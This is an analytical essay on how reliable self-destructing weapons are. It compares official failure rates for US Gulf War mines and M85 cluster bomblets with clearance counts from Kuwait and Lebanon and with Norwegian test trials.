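Engineers can use this claim to avoid assuming that two systems fail independently. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how to pair a complex system with a backup so simple that it might be perfect. Suppose testing shows that the main system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. The chance that both fail is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

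An assessor cannot simply multiply the main system's probability of failure by the backup's probability of being imperfect if one mistaken specification raises both. But this calculation does not require estimating how often two faulty programs fail on the same input, which is the hardest quantity to measure.

Past performance can reduce the number of new tests. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs that existing evidence supports, and then assumes the worst about everything else. Say the limit is 1%, and experience with similar products makes the assessor 80% sure that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. The worst case is that the rate is exactly 0.1% if the assessor is right and just over 1% if not. After *n* tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the product meets the limit is at least

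0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% confidence after 173 tests, compared with 299 in the ordinary calculation. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs 326. Bayesian confidence measures how sure the assessor should be, while ordinary confidence limits how often a bad product passes.

The saving depends on the quality of the earlier evidence, and a maker who supplies that evidence along with the product has an obvious interest in the answer. The method also still requires independent tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, warn that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

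Littlewood and Strigini reject any universal limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated for software, although engineers often cite them for a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The two argue that the limit depends on the system, because a nuclear protection system might need only a few lines of code and no operating system, while air traffic control runs on huge networks of interacting programs. They advise designers to plan for testing and proof from the start, and suggest that some systems could begin service under a less demanding requirement while experience builds up.

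## How reliable were US self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War?

US self-destructing mines left many more duds in Kuwait than the Pentagon's failure rate implies. At that rate, one failure in 10,000, the nearly 118,000 mines that US forces used in the war should have left about 12 duds. A clearance company reported 1,977 in just one of Kuwait's seven clearance sectors. The Pentagon disputes this count and is right about part of it. Without that part, the count is still about 90 times what the official rate implies, but there is no record of how many of those mines had armed or still worked.

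### The official claims

The Department of Defense told GAO that the self-destruct mechanism was 99.99% reliable and the battery backup "99.999(+)" percent reliable. It based both figures on proving ground tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years, which left no live mines. A US presentation that the United Nations circulated to the weapons convention's expert group breaks the total down into 35,093 antipersonnel and 31,165 anti-vehicle mines, tested "under full range of conditions".

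By the 3/*p* rule, 67,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 45 in a million. This supports the 99.99% claim, which allows 100 failures in a million and takes about 30,000 tests to show. Either group of mines would have been just large enough on its own. The claim for the backup allows only 10 failures in a million, so it takes about 300,000 tests to show.

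If no timer failed in the 67,000 tests, no mine needed its backup. Testers could have checked the backup by disabling some timers or measuring the batteries separately, but GAO's audit doesn't describe any such test.

Official documents also differ on what the tests showed. On 2 March 2004 USINFO (2004), a US government information service, published a question-and-answer sheet reporting "no failures of the self-destruct system" and a fact sheet stating that the mines had "never failed to destroy themselves or become inert within a set time". The fact sheet would still be correct if 50 timers had failed and all 50 batteries had then gone flat, but the question-and-answer sheet would not. A count of live mines also leaves out any that never armed.

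### Where did "6 in 1 million" come from?

The 2020 figure for mines still active after their set period comes from the Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* statement. The statement does not give the period or the calculation, and no derivation appears to be public. The policy memo, *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020), contains no failure rate.

Reporters at the Pentagon's briefing understood the figure differently. Task & Purpose gave it as the failure rate of the Gator mines in the US inventory. The Christian Science Monitor's *Land mines are back* gave it as the odds that a mine fails to self-deactivate, which would make it a rate for the backup alone. DefenceTalk quoted Victorino Mercado, the official presenting the policy, as saying that "the level of certainty is six in one million", which could mean either.

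The earlier official figures do not produce the rate of 6 in a million. Multiplying one in 10,000 by one in 100,000 gives one in a billion, which is 6,000 times lower. The proving ground tests were also too few, because showing a rate of 6 in a million with 95% confidence takes about 500,000 tests without a failure, and 67,000 give only about 33% confidence. The department may have tested many more mines by 2020, or it may have combined separate results for timers and batteries, which would be valid only if the two fail independently.

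It is also unclear whether the figure describes a new design. DefenceTalk called the current mines "a significant departure" from those used in Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq. But the Gator was the main mine of that campaign, and the department had told GAO that all US mines since 1970 shared the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design. The evidence from Kuwait applies to today's mines if they still use that design. Otherwise, the department needs new tests, because the old ones were done on different hardware.

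### What the contractor found

US aircraft dropped 116,770 Gator mines during the war, according to records the armed services gave GAO. Marine artillery fired 432 RAAM anti-tank mines and 432 ADAM antipersonnel mines, bringing the total to 117,634. The records may be incomplete. The Army, for example, found no confirmed use of mines by its own forces but was unsure whether it had laid two minefields.

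After the war, Kuwait paid the US company Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS) to clear a sector of about 3,100 square kilometres. The sector included Al Jaber airbase, where US aircraft had dropped Gators to keep Iraqi forces from using it. CMS employed more than 500 people, about 150 of them retired US military bomb disposal experts. In a 1993 report for the US Army, it listed about 118,000 unexploded US bomblets and the following mines:

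| Type of mine | Used in the whole war | Duds reported in the CMS sector | Duds as a share of all used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gator, anti-tank | 89,235 | 205 | 0.23% |
| Gator, antipersonnel | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
| RAAM, anti-tank | 432 | 746 | 173% |
| ADAM, antipersonnel | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| Total | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |

The company's work seems credible. Kuwait paid by the area cleared, not by the number of items found, so the company had nothing to gain from inflating the count. The Pentagon's own programme manager for mines visited in November 1992 and judged the company's techniques, training and record-keeping thorough and accurate. He also saw unexploded US ordnance on the battlefield.

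The count fits the Army field manual's failure rate of 2 to 5% much better than it fits the official claim. At the manual's rate, the 117,634 mines would have left about 2,350 to 5,900 duds across Kuwait and Iraq.

Pentagon experts offered GAO several possible explanations. The mines might have malfunctioned, troops might have used them wrongly, the true dud rate might have been higher than reported, or US forces might have used many thousands more mines than they recorded.

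### The Pentagon's reply

Marshall Billingslea, a senior Pentagon official, answered the draft audit in a letter for the Department of Defense. He wrote that the audit made "assertions and speculations that are not based on fact" and relied on questionable data from CMS.

His best evidence is the RAAM count. CMS could not have found 746 duds if US forces had fired only 432 of these mines, so either at least 314 of the duds were something else or US forces fired more mines than they recorded. The company also listed them as M75s, a model that the department says nobody used in the war. The ADAM count is also hard to believe, although the letter does not mention it, because it would mean that at least 43% of those mines failed.

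Billingslea gave another example of doubtful work by CMS. It had reported evidence that somebody used mines to attack an aircraft, whereas the military uses them to deny an enemy the use of an airfield.

He also objected that GAO confused mines with other unexploded ordnance. The audit discusses failed bomblets at length and describes the areas they littered as de facto minefields. In his view, this made the mines look less reliable and more harmful to US troops than they were. He has a point, because a high dud rate for bomblets without self-destruct mechanisms is not evidence of how reliable a mine's self-destruct timer is. But GAO lists the mine duds separately, so the confusion in the text does not affect the number of mine duds it reported.

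The casualty records partly support the Pentagon. Mines caused 81 of the 1,364 US casualties, and the armed services attributed none of the 81 to a US mine. GAO suggested that US mines might have caused some of another 142 casualties, whose records did not clearly identify the explosive. Billingslea replied that there was no evidence for this, and that other ordnance could just as easily have caused some of the casualties blamed on mines.

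The records contain no known victim of a US mine, but they are too poor to rule one out. According to one document, a soldier hit a mine's trip wire; according to another, the same soldier stepped on an Iraqi cluster bomb. In any case, the number of soldiers hurt depends on where they walked as well as on how many mines failed.

Finally, Billingslea complained that a single war is too narrow a basis for judging mines. He recommended four broader studies, including one by the National Research Council. GAO agreed that its audit did not fully assess whether mines are useful.

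GAO replied that the department had supplied no alternative data for the disputed count, and that the Army had used the same CMS figures to compare the cost of clearing duds with the cost of fitting bomblets with self-destruct fuzes. The Army's use of the figures gives only limited support to the mine count, because bomblets made up 98% of the US duds that CMS listed. The cost comparison would have come out much the same even if CMS had misidentified every mine.

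### How much of the count survives?

Excluding all RAAM and ADAM mines, there were still 1,046 Gator duds, about 0.9% of all the Gators used. At the official failure rate, there would have been about 12.

CMS may have misidentified some Gators too, but it would have to have been wrong about 99% of them to bring the count down to the predicted 12. If it was wrong about nine in ten, about 105 would remain. CMS may also have made the opposite error and listed some anti-tank Gators as RAAMs.

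Unrecorded use cannot explain the difference either. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, US forces would have had to use about 10.5 million Gators to leave 1,046 duds, but the US stockpile held only 694,182 in 1990.

The 0.9% is also a minimum for the share of Gators left on the ground, unless some mines were misidentified or some Gator use went unrecorded. It compares the duds from one sector with all the Gators dropped in the war, including those that aircraft scattered around suspected Scud missile sites in Iraq. If only a tenth of the Gators fell in the CMS sector, about 9% of those were still there when the company arrived.

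This affects any comparison with the 10% limit in the 1996 protocol, which did not exist during the war. The 841 dud antipersonnel Gators are 3.1% of the 27,535 used, well within that limit. But if fewer than 8,410 fell in the sector, more than 10% of those that fell there became duds. The services did not give GAO the number of mines for each area, so the sector's dud rate can't be calculated.

There is also a serious doubt that favours the Pentagon. CMS counted mines left on the ground, while the protocol counts only mines that activated. In Gator tests that GAO cites, 99% of the mines survived hitting the ground. Of those, 97% of the anti-tank mines and 95% of the antipersonnel mines armed. Applied to the Gators used in the war, these rates give about 4,000 intact mines that never armed:

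- 89,235 × 0.99 × 0.03 ≈ 2,650 anti-tank mines
- 27,535 × 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 1,360 antipersonnel mines.

This is almost four times the 1,046 Gators that CMS found. In principle, all those CMS found could have been unarmed, and every timer in an armed mine could have worked.

The mix of duds does not fit this explanation very well, though. The test rates predict about two unarmed anti-tank mines for every unarmed antipersonnel mine, but CMS reported about four antipersonnel duds for every anti-tank one. Perhaps the antipersonnel mines had an additional fault, or the company confused the two types.

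The 99.99% claim could therefore still be true of armed mines, but not of all the mines US forces dropped, unless nearly all the company's identifications were wrong. In any case, former CMS staff told GAO they treated the duds as hazardous because disturbing one might set it off.

Human Rights Watch's *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* (2004) accepts that such mines may be safer than older ones, but argues that clearing them takes just as long and may cost more. This is plausible for an area with many duds, since a team has to search all the ground to find them. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers New US Landmine Policy* (2020) also points out that self-destructing mines are no better than other mines at distinguishing civilians from soldiers, an objection that applies however reliable the mines are.

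### Later tests

The department gave GAO no results from tests of the Gator, RAAM or ADAM before the war. It did provide some later records, which document reliability problems in eight self-destructing systems.

A July 2000 Army study put the dud rate of RAAM mines at over 7% with the short-duration fuze and over 10% with the long-duration fuze. One production lot of ADAM mines failed a separate test, and the Army suspended the lot. The Selectable Lightweight Attack Munition (SLAM), a small munition with a timer, also failed to go off at the selected time. The Army suspended its use during the investigation and warned soldiers "never to approach an M2 SLAM that has been armed".

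In a test of the Volcano, a system that scatters mines from helicopters and trucks, 66 of 564 mines failed, or 11.7%. GAO gives the type of failure for only 32 of them:

- 24 had not armed
- 6 exploded early
- 1 exploded late
- 1 was a hazardous dud, meaning that it could explode.

If only hazardous duds are counted, the failure rate is about 0.18%, 66 times lower than the rate for all failures. This difference may explain how the Army could record dud rates of 7 or 10% while the department reported no live mines in 67,000 tests, because a mine that never arms is a dud but not a live mine.

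Even one hazardous dud is hard to reconcile with the official figures. If one mine in 10,000 were a hazardous dud, a sample of 564 would contain at least one about 5% of the time. At 6 in a million, this would happen in only about one in 300 samples. The test does not disprove the 2020 figure, because a dud that could explode may no longer react to a person or vehicle, and its battery might have run flat later. But the result makes the claim of a perfect test record harder to accept without seeing the data.

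### Did any mines still work after 120 days?

The CMS data cannot show whether the mines would have met the protocol's other limit, at most one working mine in 1,000 after 120 days. If all 27,535 antipersonnel Gators had armed, the limit would have allowed 27 to still work. CMS found 841, so the mines would have exceeded the limit if 28 of these, about 3%, could still detect a victim and explode. They would have met it if all the batteries were flat.

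Finding out would have required checking the duds' batteries and sensors. GAO reports no such checks, and a clearance team has good reason not to attempt them. The usual procedure for Gator duds is to wait 22 days (the longest timer setting plus a 50% safety margin) and then blow them up from a distance.

CMS staff told GAO that they had seen what they believed were Gator duds explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war. With flat batteries, the fuzes should have had no power to set off the mines. The staff suspected that the desert heat was the cause. If they were right, the duds were dangerous, but the explosions do not show that a footstep or a passing vehicle would have set them off.

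A mine that fails as a weapon can still be dangerous to handle. In one Gator test, an anti-tank mine failed to explode when triggered but activated when somebody picked it up and shook it.

US aircraft dropped 1,105 Air Force Gator dispensers during the war, more than enough to test whether their mines met the one-in-1,000 limit. Showing that they did would take about 3,000 armed mines with none still working, and 137 dispensers hold that many antipersonnel mines. With a record of where each dispenser fell, investigators could have checked every leftover mine in a few of those areas and measured the failure rate directly.

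### Evidence from other countries

In a 2005 letter quoted in a Human Rights Watch briefing paper, Richard Kidd, who ran the State Department's weapons removal office, wrote that all the mines then being cleared around the world were "persistent" ones, without self-destruct mechanisms. If he was right, self-destructing mines were causing deminers little work by then, which could mean either that the mines were reliable or that armies had rarely used them. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that, before the reports from Iran in 2026, the United States had not used anti-tank mines in any meaningful way since 1991, or antipersonnel mines since 2002.

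Deminers in at least 28 countries have reported clearing US-made antipersonnel mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *United States* country profile. The United States exported more than 5.6 million of these mines between 1969 and 1992. These figures do not give a failure rate for the self-destructing types, because calculating one requires knowing how many of each type armies laid and how many of those failed.

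The same is true of the self-destructing mines that Russian forces have scattered in Ukraine. A clearance team can count the mines that remain, but it can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many the Russians scattered there.

The suspected Gator mines near Shiraz could provide a better test. Some reportedly exploded after people handled them, but they may still have been within their set time, so this is not evidence that their timers failed. The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* notes that this model can be dangerous to move, although it has no known anti-handling device. Even on the longest setting, every mine should have self-destructed after 15 days, so any that remained would be a dud. An Air Force Gator dispenser holds 72 anti-tank mines, so investigators could estimate the dud rate from an Iranian count of the leftover mines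 and a US record of the number of dispensers dropped.

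## How reliable were self-destructing bomblets in Iraq and Lebanon?

At three sites in southern Lebanon, roughly 10 to 12% of M85 bomblets failed to explode, although the maker advertised a failure rate below 1%. King and colleagues calculated these rates from the duds and shell parts left after the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. British forces had fired the M85 in Iraq in 2003, and much weaker evidence from there also suggests that it failed more often than advertised.

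Israel Military Industries (IMI), a state-owned company, developed the M85 because older American bomblets often failed. IMI reported making more than 60 million by 2002, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*, and companies in several other countries made or assembled them under licence. Many military experts considered the M85 one of the most reliable bomblets. As of 2007, it was the only self-destructing bomblet with documented use in combat.

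### Iraq, 2003

British artillery fired 2,098 M85 shells in Iraq, mostly around Basra. At 49 bomblets per shell, that makes 102,802 bomblets. The Ministry of Defence later said that commanders had assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. But in June 2003 the armed forces minister, Adam Ingram, gave Parliament a "proven maximum" of 2%, as Hansard's *Written Answers To Questions* (2003) record. Ingram also said that the ministry's target for the shell was a reliability of at least 95%, which allows 5% of bomblets to fail. The table compares these figures with what one clearance expert remembered:

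| Failure rate | Origin | Duds per shell | Duds in Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74% | Commanders' assumption | 0.4 | 760 |
| 2% | Minister's maximum | 1 | 2,060 |
| 5% | Most that the target allows | 2.5 | 5,140 |
| 4 to 8% | Clearance expert's memory | 2 to 4 | 4,200 to 8,400 |

The lowest figure comes from acceptance tests of 60 shells, in which 22 of 2,940 bomblets (0.75%) failed. Those tests were too small to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1%, because a design that fails exactly 1% of the time would do at least this well in about one in ten such trials. When Britain tested its shells again in 2005, 2.3% of the bomblets failed, more than the minister's maximum.

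The clearance expert was Knut Furunes, who had served in a Norwegian engineer unit under British command. He told King and colleagues that a shell normally left two or three duds, and sometimes four. DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation, said its staff had also found significant numbers of M85s, and Human Rights Watch found duds in several parts of Basra. Neither gave a number per shell.

This is weak evidence for a failure rate. Furunes spoke four years after the war, and nobody had kept systematic records that could confirm his account. By then he was running the Lebanon clearance programme of Norwegian People's Aid, one of the organisations behind the study. If several shells had landed close together, he may have counted duds from two of them as coming from one.

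Clearance staff also mostly see the shells that leave duds. If 0.74% of bomblets fail, independently of each other, about 70% of shells leave none. But this selection effect can't fully explain what Furunes remembered. At that failure rate, only about one in six of the shells that leave any duds would leave more than one. Even at 2%, only about two in five would. If two or three duds per shell really was normal, both official figures were probably too low.

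The British government was well placed to measure the failure rate, because its forces were already helping to mark and document around 400 sites with unexploded ordnance. Ingram told Parliament that establishing the exact rate on the ground would require further evaluation. But in November 2003, when an MP asked how many unexploded bomblets teams had found inside Basra, the development secretary replied that the information was not available, according to Hansard (2003). No results from the evaluation Ingram described appear to be public.

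Rappert (2005), in *Out of Balance*, accuses the government of failing to collect field data on cluster munitions and of ignoring the data it had in favour of manufacturers' claims. He wrote the report for Landmine Action, which was campaigning for a moratorium on the weapons, but the ministers' answers support at least his first criticism.

The shells used in Iraq were bought in 1996 and had a shelf life of ten years, according to Hansard (2004), so age does not obviously explain any failures there. Human Rights Watch concluded that the M85's low advertised failure rate had "lulled" British forces into using the weapon less carefully, which may have increased the danger to civilians.

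### Counting duds and shells in Lebanon

Israel fired perhaps four million bomblets into southern Lebanon in 2006. Most were older American types without self-destruct mechanisms, and the UN-backed centre coordinating clearance thought 25% was a realistic failure rate for all types together. M85s made up 6,892, or about 5%, of the duds that clearance teams had destroyed by January 2008, although that count includes a version with no self-destruct mechanism. In April 2007 an M85 killed a woman in the village of Aynata when she disturbed it while working in her garden.

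Three organisations carried out the M85 study: C King Associates, a British bomb disposal consultancy; the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which advises Norway's armed forces; and Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and was campaigning against cluster munitions. Norway's foreign ministry, which was promoting a treaty against these weapons, paid for the work. That is a reason to check the method with some care, but not everyone involved had an interest in finding the M85 unreliable, since Norway's army had M85s.

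To calculate a failure rate, the researchers needed the number of bomblets fired as well as the number of duds. Israel had not released its firing records, so they worked out the number of shells from the debris. When a shell opens, its base falls off and lands among or behind the bomblets. The empty casing flies on and usually leaves a distinct crater further along the line of fire. The researchers also looked for packing material, ribbons, the plate that pushes the bomblets out, and the small holes made by exploding bomblets, and they interviewed landowners and goat herders.

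The bases also helped to identify the type of shell. One Israeli shell held 63 M85s and had a plain base, while another held 49 and had a base that produced gas to extend the shell's range. The researchers found only gas-producing bases at the M85 sites they studied, so they counted 49 bomblets per shell.

The researchers began with 107 places where clearance organisations had reported either the M85 or what the researchers called the "non-SD Bantam", a lookalike without a self-destruct mechanism. They verified 19 as M85 sites and 11 as Bantam sites, and examined six of the M85 sites in detail. At four of the six, a specially trained team searched the surface and then used metal detectors to search to a depth of 20 centimetres. The team photographed each dud and recorded its position and whether it had armed.

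King and colleagues left out duds from shells that had opened too low or hit the ground unopened, because they wanted to measure the reliability of the bomblet, not of the shell. At a site called CBU 601 Alpha, three of the four shells had not opened properly. The fourth left 6 duds out of 49 bomblets (12.2%), while all four together left 49 duds out of 196 (25%). The higher figure matters more to the people who live there, since a dud is just as dangerous whichever part failed.

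### From duds to a percentage

CBU 804, a stony site near the village of Aytarun, shows how the calculation works. The research team found seven duds, one of them buried. The Lebanese army had already destroyed 11 others whose positions the researchers could establish, and the landowner pointed out where another had exploded and killed a goat, bringing the total to 19. The army reported three more, which the researchers left out because they could not verify them.

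The team found two empty casings and four shell bases, so it assumed four shells with 49 bomblets each, or 196 in total. Of these, 19 failed, a rate of about 9.7%, which the study gives as 9.6%. One of the bases may have come from a shell that scattered its bomblets outside the site. The researchers thought three shells more likely, which would make the failure rate 12.9%.

The number of shells was clear enough for a calculation at three of the six sites:

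| Site | Shells that opened properly | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | 4 | 196 | 19 | 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together, the sites had 42 duds out of 392 bomblets, or 10.7%. A failure rate of 1% would have produced about four.

At the other three sites, the researchers reversed the calculation to estimate how many shells Israel would have had to fire to leave the duds found there if only 1% of bomblets failed. In an olive grove at Blida, a clearance team removed 26 duds in two days. Leaving that many at a 1% failure rate would have taken more than 50 shells. Another site had about 20 duds in an area 50 metres square, which would have taken about 40 shells. The researchers found no sign of such heavy fire at either site. This is good evidence against a 1% failure rate, but it can't distinguish a rate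 of 5% from one of 15%.

About half the duds from shells that had opened properly were fully armed, which means both the impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism had failed. If 10% of bomblets failed, about 5% were armed duds. That is about 83 times the "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06% claimed for the M85.

### Could the true rate have been lower?

King and colleagues looked only at places where somebody had already reported duds, so they would have missed any shell whose bomblets all exploded. They acknowledge that this skewed the sample. The effect would be small if every shell had the same failure rate. At a rate of 1%, about 61% of shells would leave no duds, and the rest would leave an average of 1.3 each. Examining only the shells that left duds would give a rate of about 2.6%, still far below 10%.

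The bias could be much larger if some shells were worse than others. Suppose half of them left 10% of their bomblets as duds and the other half left none. Every site on the list would show a rate of about 10%, but the true average would be 5%. The researchers say they did not set out to estimate an average for the whole war, although they also describe a "consistent dud rate" of around 10%.

The sample is also less varied than three separate sites might suggest. The study's coordinates put CBU 804 and CBU 805 only about 250 metres apart, although its written descriptions put them further apart. The same guns may have fired shells from the same batch at both sites. Every M85 the researchers saw in Lebanon dated from 1990. They doubted that age had much effect on well-maintained ammunition, but these bomblets were 16 years old, past the ten-year shelf life of Britain's M85 shells. The results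 are therefore better evidence about Israel's 1990 stock than about newly made M85s.

The researchers didn't have Israel's firing records, so they could have missed shells whose casings had been taken away or had landed outside the search area. But Israel would have had to fire about 86 shells at the three sites, not eight, for the 42 duds to represent a failure rate of 1%. The researchers could more plausibly have missed half the shells, which would lower the rate to about 5%. They may also have missed duds that residents had removed or that lay deeper than 20 centimetres, which would make the true rate higher.

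One other estimate from Lebanon was much lower. The Mines Advisory Group, a British clearance charity, estimated that 1.5 to 3% of M85s had failed at Kfar Seer. The group was responding to a particular report of duds and had not searched the whole area. It recommended a full search, saying "undoubtedly more items would be found". A rate of 1.5 to 3% means about one dud per shell, so finding one more per shell would raise the estimate to between 3.5 and 5%.

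Other specialists gave higher estimates. Østern's *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities* quotes an earlier assessment by the Norwegian defence institute that 5 to 10% seemed likely, although the institute did not rule out a higher or lower rate. Human Rights Watch reports that weapons experts and the clearance centre put the rate at 10% or higher. These estimates provide little independent confirmation, because they come partly from people who worked on the study or helped with it.

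Finally, clearance teams could have mistaken Bantams for M85s. The two have identical bodies but different-looking fuzes, and teams in Lebanon called both M85s. The researchers say they photographed every bomblet and had no doubt about the identifications. They found no other type of bomblet among the M85s at the six sites. Their evidence is weakest for CBU 804, where they found only seven of the 19 duds themselves, but those seven alone would give a failure rate of 3.6%.

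A rate of 1% or less at these sites is therefore very hard to defend. An average of 5% across all the M85s Israel fired is quite possible, and eight shells are too few to rule out a somewhat lower average.

### Did the self-destruct mechanism help?

The M85 left a smaller share of duds than the American bomblets, but its self-destruct mechanism may not be the reason. The American bomblets had different designs, and some were older or less well made. Nobody knows how many M85s the mechanism destroyed in Lebanon, because a bomblet that explodes a few seconds late leaves much the same traces as one that explodes on landing.

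The Bantam would have made a better comparison, because it is similar to the M85 but has no self-destruct mechanism. The researchers verified 11 Bantam sites but published no failure rate for them. If the Bantam failed about as often as the M85 at similar sites, the M85's self-destruct mechanism probably made little difference. If the Bantam failed 20% of the time, the mechanism may have prevented about half the duds.

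### What Israel and the makers replied

IMI defended the M85 in a letter to an Australian Senate committee in February 2007, after the war but before the study appeared. It compared the M85's hazardous dud rate of 0.06% with rates of 20 to 40% for American bomblets. But King and colleagues point out that the American figures appear to include all duds, while the M85's includes only armed ones.

In 2008, after the study appeared, IMI still claimed a failure rate below 1%, according to Ynetnews' *IDF to halt use of US cluster bombs*, a Reuters report. Israeli defence officials said the country was buying fewer American cluster munitions and switching to the M85. They blamed the duds in Lebanon on American weapons that were badly designed or had been stored too long. They also disputed a UN estimate that 30 to 40% of all the bomblets had failed, and put the rate below 15%.

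That reply does not refute the study, because an overall failure rate below 15% is compatible with a 10% rate for the M85. Neither IMI nor the Israeli army appears to have published a rebuttal of the calculations for the three sites. Israel could test those calculations by releasing the number of M85 shells it fired at each site.

Switzerland argued that technical changes made its version of the M85 different from the bomblets used in Lebanon. King and colleagues replied that such small changes would not prevent most of the failures they had identified. Their argument from the design is reasonable, but they had no combat data on the Swiss version.

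Supporters of newer bomblets now make a similar argument, that better self-destruct mechanisms have largely solved the problem. Norwegian People's Aid rejects this in its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which accompanies the unchanged study, and says that no cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully alters the study's main conclusions. Neither the notice nor the claims it quotes give a combat failure rate for any of the newer designs.

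## Why did test ranges and battlefields give different figures?

Armies tested the M85 on hard, flat ground, where almost every bomblet that armed exploded on landing and very few needed the self-destruct mechanism. The tests therefore gave little evidence of how the mechanism performs where the impact fuze often fails. Test crews also had time to check their work, used fairly new ammunition and fired under a narrow range of conditions.

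Other bomblets, mostly ones without self-destruct mechanisms, show a similar gap. According to Human Rights Watch, manufacturers often claim that 2 to 5% fail, while clearance staff frequently report 10 to 30%.

### Norway's trials in 2006

In July 2004 Norway told other governments that no more than 1% of its bomblets could be duds, whatever the climate or terrain. But in the autumn of 2005 Britain tested its M85 shells in Norway, and 2.3% of the bomblets failed. In a test of Norway's own stock, 2.04% failed. After these results reached the media, the Norwegian defence minister ordered new trials.

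Over three weeks in September and October 2006, the army fired 192 shells containing 9,408 M85 bomblets onto a range at Hjerkinn, in the mountains. The target was a gently sloping field of sand and gravel. Acoustic and optical sensors recorded the time and place of each explosion, which made it possible to tell a bomblet that exploded on landing from one that self-destructed a few seconds later. King and colleagues published the results for two propellant charges. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the range of true failure rates that fit each result at 95% confidence:

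| Propellant charge | Muzzle velocity | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 modules | 636 m/s | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% | 0.7 to 1.2% |
| 5 modules | 791 m/s | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% | 1.1 to 2.0% |
| Both | | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% | 0.9 to 1.3% |

The combined result neither proved nor disproved that the M85 met the 1% limit. Proof would have required no more than about 77 duds, but a design that fails exactly 1% of the time would leave 104 or more in about one such trial in six. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because bomblets from the same shell may fail together.

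The result for the higher charge is clearer. If the true dud rate were 1%, a trial of that size would leave 46 or more duds less than 1% of the time. Norway had said its limit would hold in any climate and terrain, so it could hardly justify a higher rate when its gunners used more propellant. After the trials, the government extended the existing moratorium on its cluster munitions.

### Only 35 bomblets needed the self-destruct mechanism

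Of the 9,304 bomblets that exploded, only 26 did so because of the self-destruct mechanism. Another nine armed but did not explode. The trial therefore tested the mechanism 35 times, and it failed nine times (about 26%). The other 95 duds never armed, so their mechanisms could not act.

With a sample of only 35, the true failure rate of the mechanism could be anywhere from about 12% to 43%. Earlier Norwegian tests had found that it failed 20 to 30% of the time, which is consistent with the 2006 result.

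Without the mechanism, the trial would have left 130 duds, a failure rate of 1.38%. The mechanism prevented a fifth of them. Even a perfect mechanism would have left the 95 unarmed duds, which alone were 1.01% of the bomblets fired.

The mechanism had so little to do because the impact fuze failed in only 0.4% of the bomblets that armed. On softer ground it would fail more often. The table below shows what would happen if the impact fuze got worse but everything else stayed as it was at Hjerkinn, with 95 bomblets failing to arm and the self-destruct mechanism failing 26% of the time:

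| Armed bomblets whose impact fuze fails | Duds out of 9,408 | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (as in the trial) | 104 | 1.1% |
| 5% | 215 | 2.3% |
| 10% | 334 | 3.6% |
| 20% | 574 | 6.1% |
| 40% | 1,053 | 11.2% |

A bomblet could thus have a failure rate of about 1% on gravel and 6% in a ploughed field with the same self-destruct mechanism. *M85 study revisited* (Østern, 2025) makes the same criticism of tests on hard ground.

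### What goes wrong between the gun and the ground

The M85 bomblet needs spin to arm, but too much spin can break it. In the Norwegian trials, the failure rate rose when shells were spinning faster than about 160 turns a second as they opened. King and colleagues estimate a spin of 147 to 162 turns a second for a medium charge, 185 to 195 for a high charge, and more than 200 for the strongest charge, which requires a longer barrel than Norway's guns had. They did not know which charges Israel used in Lebanon, but armies commonly fire this type of long-range shell only with high charges. If Israel did the same, its bomblets probably spun faster than those in the Norwegian trials.

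Much of the damage happens as the bomblets leave the shell. They travel in stacks, with the fuze of each one in the hollow base of the next. When the spin throws a stack outwards, one bomblet can lever against its neighbour and crush the slot that holds the slide. The slide weighs only 4.5 grams, so the spin cannot force it through the crushed opening, and the bomblet never arms. In other bomblets, the spin bends a small tab and releases the pin and spring that should control the slide.

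Bomblets can also damage each other by exploding in mid-air. In the Norwegian tests, one or two bomblets from a shell typically exploded this way, and in an extreme case ten did, sending fragments into the others. A mid-air explosion leaves no dud, so it does not add to the failure rate, even though it is useless against a target on the ground.

The gun crew sets the time at which the shell opens. If it opens below about 200 metres, the bomblets hit the ground faster and at more of a slant. If it opens above about 700 metres, the delay charge can set them off before they land. Over steep ground, a small range error can change the opening height considerably. Tired crews under fire are more likely to make such errors than crews on a test range, but this probably doesn't explain much of the failure rate in Lebanon. The Israeli gunners were not under fire from enemy artillery, and King and colleagues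 left out shells that had clearly opened too low.

Mud, snow or undergrowth can cushion a 290-gram bomblet enough to stop its fuze from working, but would barely affect a heavy artillery shell. Branches can also catch the ribbon and leave an armed bomblet hanging in a tree. Norway tried to test for this in 1999 by planting spruce trees on the range. No bomblets caught in them, and the testers concluded that vegetation had no effect on the failure rate. In Lebanon, olive trees caught many bomblets.

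Age may matter more than King and colleagues allow. The bomblets in the 2006 trials were eight or nine years old, about half the age of those in Lebanon. At the Lebanese sites, roughly 5% of bomblets became unarmed duds, about 5 times the Norwegian rate, and another 5% became armed duds, about 50 times the Norwegian rate.

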